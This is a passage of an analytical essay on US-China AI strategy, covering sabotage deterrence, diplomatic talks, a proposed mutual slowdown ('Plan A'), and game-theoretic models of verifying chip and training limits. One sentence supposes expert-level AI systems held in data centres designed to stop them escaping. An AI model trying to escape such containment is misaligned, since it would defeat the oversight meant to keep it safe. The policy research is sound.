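| 90% | 2% | 18% |
| 80% | 4% | 16% |
| 60% | 8% | 12% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |

If sabotage works 80% of the time, a leader that goes ahead has a 20% chance of winning 10, which is worth 2. A 4% risk of war cancels that gain. The rival avoids an expected loss of 8 by attacking, so it will accept a risk of war of up to 16%. If the risk is between 4% and 16%, the rival's threat is credible and the leader holds back, which is a Nash equilibrium. When sabotage works no more than half the time, no level of risk both deters the leader and keeps the threat credible.

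So in this example deterrence needs some danger of war, but not too much. It needs less danger if the leader also loses money when its project fails. Suppose sabotage has an 80% chance of success and would waste an investment worth 2. A risk of war just under 1% is then enough to deter the leader. Rehman and colleagues' objection is therefore weaker for very expensive projects, provided the threat comes before the developer has spent the money.

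Both governments must also judge the risks in roughly the same way. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on, so the United States might think it was bluffing. China would then have to attack or back down.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can help even if a country is determined to race. That country would have to spend money on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and it would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. A rival could also begin with minor interference to show that it was serious. These measures might slow a race, but if a state has to use sabotage to send a message, the threat alone has not deterred its rival.

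### One estimate of the odds

Delaney breaks the argument into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. He gives a 60% chance that China, if it expects this, will delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

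These are one researcher's judgements, and the three steps affect one another. China is less likely to attack, for example, if it expects the United States to fight back. The calculation is also about sabotage that happens and succeeds, so much of the 25% is coercion rather than the peaceful standoff that MAIM is meant to produce.

The first step looks doubtful at present. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not expect a sudden, profound disadvantage, which agrees with Chan's account of official thinking in Beijing. If the chance of this step were 30% instead of 70%, the result would fall to about 11%. Delaney expects China to become more aware of the stakes as AI improves. Even then, China might prefer to follow closely or steal American models, which would narrow the gap with less risk of war.

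### Protect data centres or leave them exposed?

MAIM works only if each country's projects stay vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could escape retaliation. Mazarr draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War. He attributes the nuclear peace to weapons that could survive a first strike and so left neither side a reason to attack early.

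Both describe the same nuclear balance, in which the superpowers protected many of their weapons and left their cities exposed. An AI project cannot be separated into a protected part and an exposed part, because the source of the feared advantage is also what the rival threatens to destroy. Protecting the project removes the rival's temptation to attack, but also the check on a country that wants to dominate.

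Under Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", the two countries would promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would also disperse and harden its data centres, watch the other closely and avoid falling far behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making AI development more resilient. Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence emerging gradually and unevenly, as he expects, so that no single step gives one country control. He accepts that a sudden threshold could change this. A country that had hardened its data centres would then be harder to stop.

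The choice also affects the American lead. Better security would slow the spread of American methods and, in Gan's model, allow the United States a longer safe pause. Yet Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of security, because rivals need to see what a project is doing and be able to disrupt it by cyberattack. The United States cannot fully protect its secrets and also leave China confident that it could stop an American bid for superintelligence.

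Delaney thinks the choice between MAIM and an American race depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment without extra time, and how much one values a future shared with China. Someone who expects an unrestrained race to end in a loss of control might accept some risk of war to slow it, while someone more confident about alignment would have less reason to take that risk.

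### More than two countries could make the threat

MAIM does not require that only two countries lead in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a project can expect to be disabled if "any rival" considers the risk unacceptable. A country that cannot build frontier AI can therefore still take part if it can disrupt other countries' projects. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage, since it has little hope of competing in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

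If more countries could attack, a secret bid for dominance would be riskier, but there would also be more chances for error. If each watching country had a 5% chance per year of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, the yearly chance of at least one such mistake would rise from 5% with one country to about 14% with three, assuming their errors were independent. A country that suffered an anonymous attack might also blame the wrong rival. Attribution therefore matters more than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, because a threat can deter without it, but a victim that retaliates needs to know who attacked.

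A third country could also upset an understanding between the United States and China. If the two slowly developed superintelligence together, they might not fear each other, but Russia could fear both. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff to last for decades. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept inspections, which could show that a data centre was not building a dangerous system. Those inspections would have to convince every country able to attack the data centre, including Russia.

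## Could the two governments agree to slow down and check each other?

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about accidents, but they have not agreed to slow down. An agreement to slow down would also need verification, a way for each country to check whether the other was complying.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the meeting ended without a joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much by making this promise, and neither could check whether the other kept it.

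Trump and Xi went slightly further at their Washington summit in September 2026, agreeing to set up the incident channel and to hold talks on AI by November. Negotiators had discussed AI during trade consultations just before the summit (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The White House calls the planned talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The name isn't evidence that either government expects superintelligence soon. Trump told reporters he prefers it because "artificial" means "fake", according to CBS News, and China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respects the American wording (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

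On 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Eight days later in Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that they should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, Global Times reports. A government can support both aims without slowing AI development. According to the Chinese account, the two sides promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

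In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that to set up even the incident channel, each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. He thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would reveal little about what the other was building.

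In September, Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" and said he doesn't want to reveal more: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." An analyst in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* says he may also find it harder to deliver on his promises to Xi since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. The think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue more modestly, to write joint guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify an agreement. This would not commit either country to slowing down, but it could save time if they later wanted to.

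### Plan A

*AI 2040*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in July 2026, describes in detail how a mutual slowdown could work. The group calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and move on to superintelligence in 2040. The scenario assumes that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had done nothing.

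*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a contributor's post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an agreement in which the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and move them into data centres that both can inspect. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models, but only up to a capability limit that rises for both countries together. During the pause, AI systems as able as the best human experts would work on alignment in data centres designed to stop them from escaping.

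The plan assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat if cheating benefits them. Under the plan, China agrees partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. But the United States would have to give up the lead that the White House wants to keep, so its consent may be harder to get than China's. Some critics reject the plan's starting point. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

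*Introducing Plan A* gives several reasons not to make the slowdown last much longer. Arms agreements tend to break down, a hidden project could slowly catch up, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let people build dangerous systems on equipment too small to find. A longer slowdown would also postpone the help AI could give against other dangers, such as engineered pandemics.

### Counting chips and checking training runs

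Chips are the easiest part of AI development to check. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that such inspections could start immediately if governments gave inspectors access. Chips could also report their own location, which would reduce the need for visits.

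Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to an approved data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect this to work for now because nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. A developer could declare each training run in advance, and inspectors could compare the declaration with the data centre's power use and network traffic. They could also repeat part of the run to check that it gives the recorded result. Some of these methods are unfinished, and the *Astral Codex Ten* post estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to prepare. If inspectors still had doubts, they could have the chips switched off.

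Governments would also have to decide which training runs to ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking used four times that much. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, which is higher than the estimate for xAI's Grok 4. These would let developers keep training models as large as today's, which the draft treaty would prohibit.

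### Hidden data centres

A hidden data centre is much harder to check than a declared one. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around ten megawatts, mainly because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

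These figures apply to sites that nobody has tried to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding a site at the upper end would be difficult. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Sales records help too, but they have gaps. Researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work would trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

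The AI Futures Project is more optimistic and estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of China's chips at the end of 2025 would have been just under 30,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody outside China knows its total nearly that precisely, since the estimated range for smuggled chips alone spans more than a million H100-equivalents. Access to Chinese records and data centres would narrow that range, but perhaps not to 30,000. The AI Futures Project says in *Additional research for Plan A* that it has "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects.

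A government could also try to avoid large sites by linking many small computers. But the largest successful training run of this kind has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The post cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model this way would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could enlist in secret.

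### Research that needs only a few chips

Limits on compute don't stop developers from finding better algorithms, which let them build more capable models with the same chips. Plan A requires research to be open, so that neither country can advance in secret. The draft treaty would ban some research altogether.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could enforce such a ban. It cites a study of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, too little compute to detect. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret project would still need large tests before relying on them.

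Monitoring researchers may be easier than finding their equipment. Scher thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. Inspectors could interview them, reward whistleblowers, or work permanently inside AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets if both governments trusted it.

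Scher guesses that a legal ban would reduce work on frontier AI by 90–99%, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative. It applies mainly to people acting without their government's support, and a ban would protect much less against a secret state project. Such projects will become harder to detect as AI systems do more of the research, because a government can copy an AI system and run it in secret.

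### How much monitoring is enough?

An agreement can work even if some cheating would go undetected, as long as the risk of getting caught makes cheating unattractive. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how much monitoring this requires. In his example, two countries, one six months behind the other, agree to stop making AI more capable for up to three years while they continue safety research.

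In the model, each country values survival at 1 and control over AI at 4. They share control equally if both pause or both race. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances secretly and 40% if both race. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

| Choices | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 90% × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 each |
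| One advances and escapes detection | 80% × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 for that country |
| The other keeps waiting | 80% × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 for that country |
| Both race | 60% × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 each |

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a higher payoff by advancing than by pausing, whether the other pauses (3.2 instead of 2.5) or advances (1.0 instead of 0.6).

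Monitoring lowers the value of cheating, because a country that discovers the other's secret advance in time can start developing again, and both then get 1.0. If the chance of timely discovery is 32%, cheating is worth 68% × 3.2 + 32% × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as pausing. So a chance of about one in three is enough to deter cheating in this example.

Discovery is timely only if it comes before the cheating country catches up. At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Monitoring that gives a 32% chance of discovery within those 12 months lowers each country's payoff by 0.86. Both would accept that loss, because the agreement is worth 1.5 more than a race. If the follower needs less time, inspectors must work faster, and the loss rises in proportion. At 6.89 months, the loss reaches 1.5 and cancels the agreement's advantage over a race.

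### An agreement that gets harder to keep

In Gan's model, compute keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months. The two countries' AI systems stay the same, but a secret project that starts later has more chips and catches up faster.

| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from pausing, after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
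| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 the countries would rather race than keep up the monitoring. The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months.

How long the agreement could last depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, after which the pause would end before a country that cheated could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start at all. If a country needed two months to restart its own development, the agreement could last only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

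The countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and check that both are doing it. In one version of the example, this lowers the risk during the pause from 10% to 6.8%, which makes the agreement more valuable and means it can last until month 25.5.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so none of these dates is a forecast. A 32% chance of discovery might also not satisfy a government, since an attempt to cheat would still have a 68% chance of success. Even at the start, the most monitoring that both countries would pay for gives them only a 49% chance of discovering cheating in time.

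A more dangerous race doesn't always make the agreement stronger. In Gan's own takeoff scenario, a race carries an 80% risk rather than 40%. A leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart wouldn't be credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous and the threat more believable, and the agreement can hold from about month six to month ten. If a race carried a 28% risk instead, the agreement would bring too little benefit to justify the monitoring beyond the first few days.

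The example also assumes that briefly overtaking the leader is valuable in itself. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats for the whole three years overtakes the paused leader, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the end of the takeoff period first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

### When the rivals are close

An agreement is harder to keep when the follower has more compute. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from breaking the agreement takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and neither country would pay for that much. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement would be possible again.

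The United States and China fall between these cases. IFP's compute figures imply a catch-up time of about nine months, so Gan's agreement could last eight months instead of 18.9.

If both countries have equally capable models, one that secretly advances its own moves ahead immediately, so an agreement can hold only if a small lead is not decisive. If a decisive lead requires as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months, the agreement can last about a year, but if six months' worth is enough, the agreement cannot start.

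This is a problem for Plan A, which gives China a reason to join by offering it a tie and then pauses both countries for five years. But the plan also controls the supply of new chips, so a country that cheated would have only a small share of the compute that the cheat has in Gan's model. If both countries paused at the start of Gan's takeoff period and one hid 1.5% of its compute, the hidden project would begin about an eighth as fast as that country's full programme, by the model's square-root rule for compute. By Gan's formula, the hidden project would need almost 12 years without new chips to make the progress that a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months. It would need just over three years if its compute doubled every six months.

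The 12-year figure is consistent with the AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade, though both make little allowance for methods the covert project might learn from others. The figure suggests that inspectors could tolerate a few hidden chips if they could stop more from reaching the same site.

### What nuclear arms control suggests

American and Soviet negotiators also had to consider whether they would discover cheating in time to respond. Gan cites an American assessment of START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, that separated the tasks of collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready.

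Nuclear arms agreements were in some ways easier to check than an AI agreement would be. Missile silos stay in one place, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means that each used to monitor the other. Small violations were also less dangerous, because a few hidden missiles would not have stopped the victim of an attack from retaliating. A small secret AI project might matter more if it found a much better algorithm.

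Inspections can threaten a country's security. Gan cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also reveal weaknesses. An inspector in an American data centre, for example, might learn how to copy its models or where to attack it. Gan's game includes only the money and staff that monitoring takes, so it may understate the downside of inspections.

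A right to inspect also does little good if governments don't use it. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, with no right of refusal, but no member has ever demanded one.

Arms agreements also depend on the wider relationship between the countries. In 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty expired in 2026. According to Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026), Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen that November, declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. That is much less than the limits and inspections New START provided.

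An AI agreement would also have to specify when its restrictions are no longer needed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that none of the nuclear, biological and environmental treaties he surveyed does so. The omission is a bigger problem for AI, because countries want its benefits and would accept an open-ended pause less readily than a ban on biological weapons. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation decides what developers must show before they can continue.

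### Two signatories may not be enough

Two countries can reach an agreement more easily than many can, partly because neither can leave enforcement to others. If one cheats, the other can respond without having to persuade a large group to act.

But the two governments would still need help from countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment, because tracking every new chip would require access to TSMC's factories in Taiwan and to suppliers in the Netherlands and South Korea. Plan A offers other countries access to the best AI systems, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth the systems create. In return, those countries follow the rules, though they don't get a full vote.

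More countries would matter to the agreement over time. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to build a dangerous system, so more governments and eventually private groups could build one outside the agreement. If the United States and China stopped advancing, a third country could also catch up with them.

Finke bases his notice period for leaving the agreement on a scenario in which a country outside it buys enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so he recommends that members give four months' notice, which would let them resume development before the outsider caught up.
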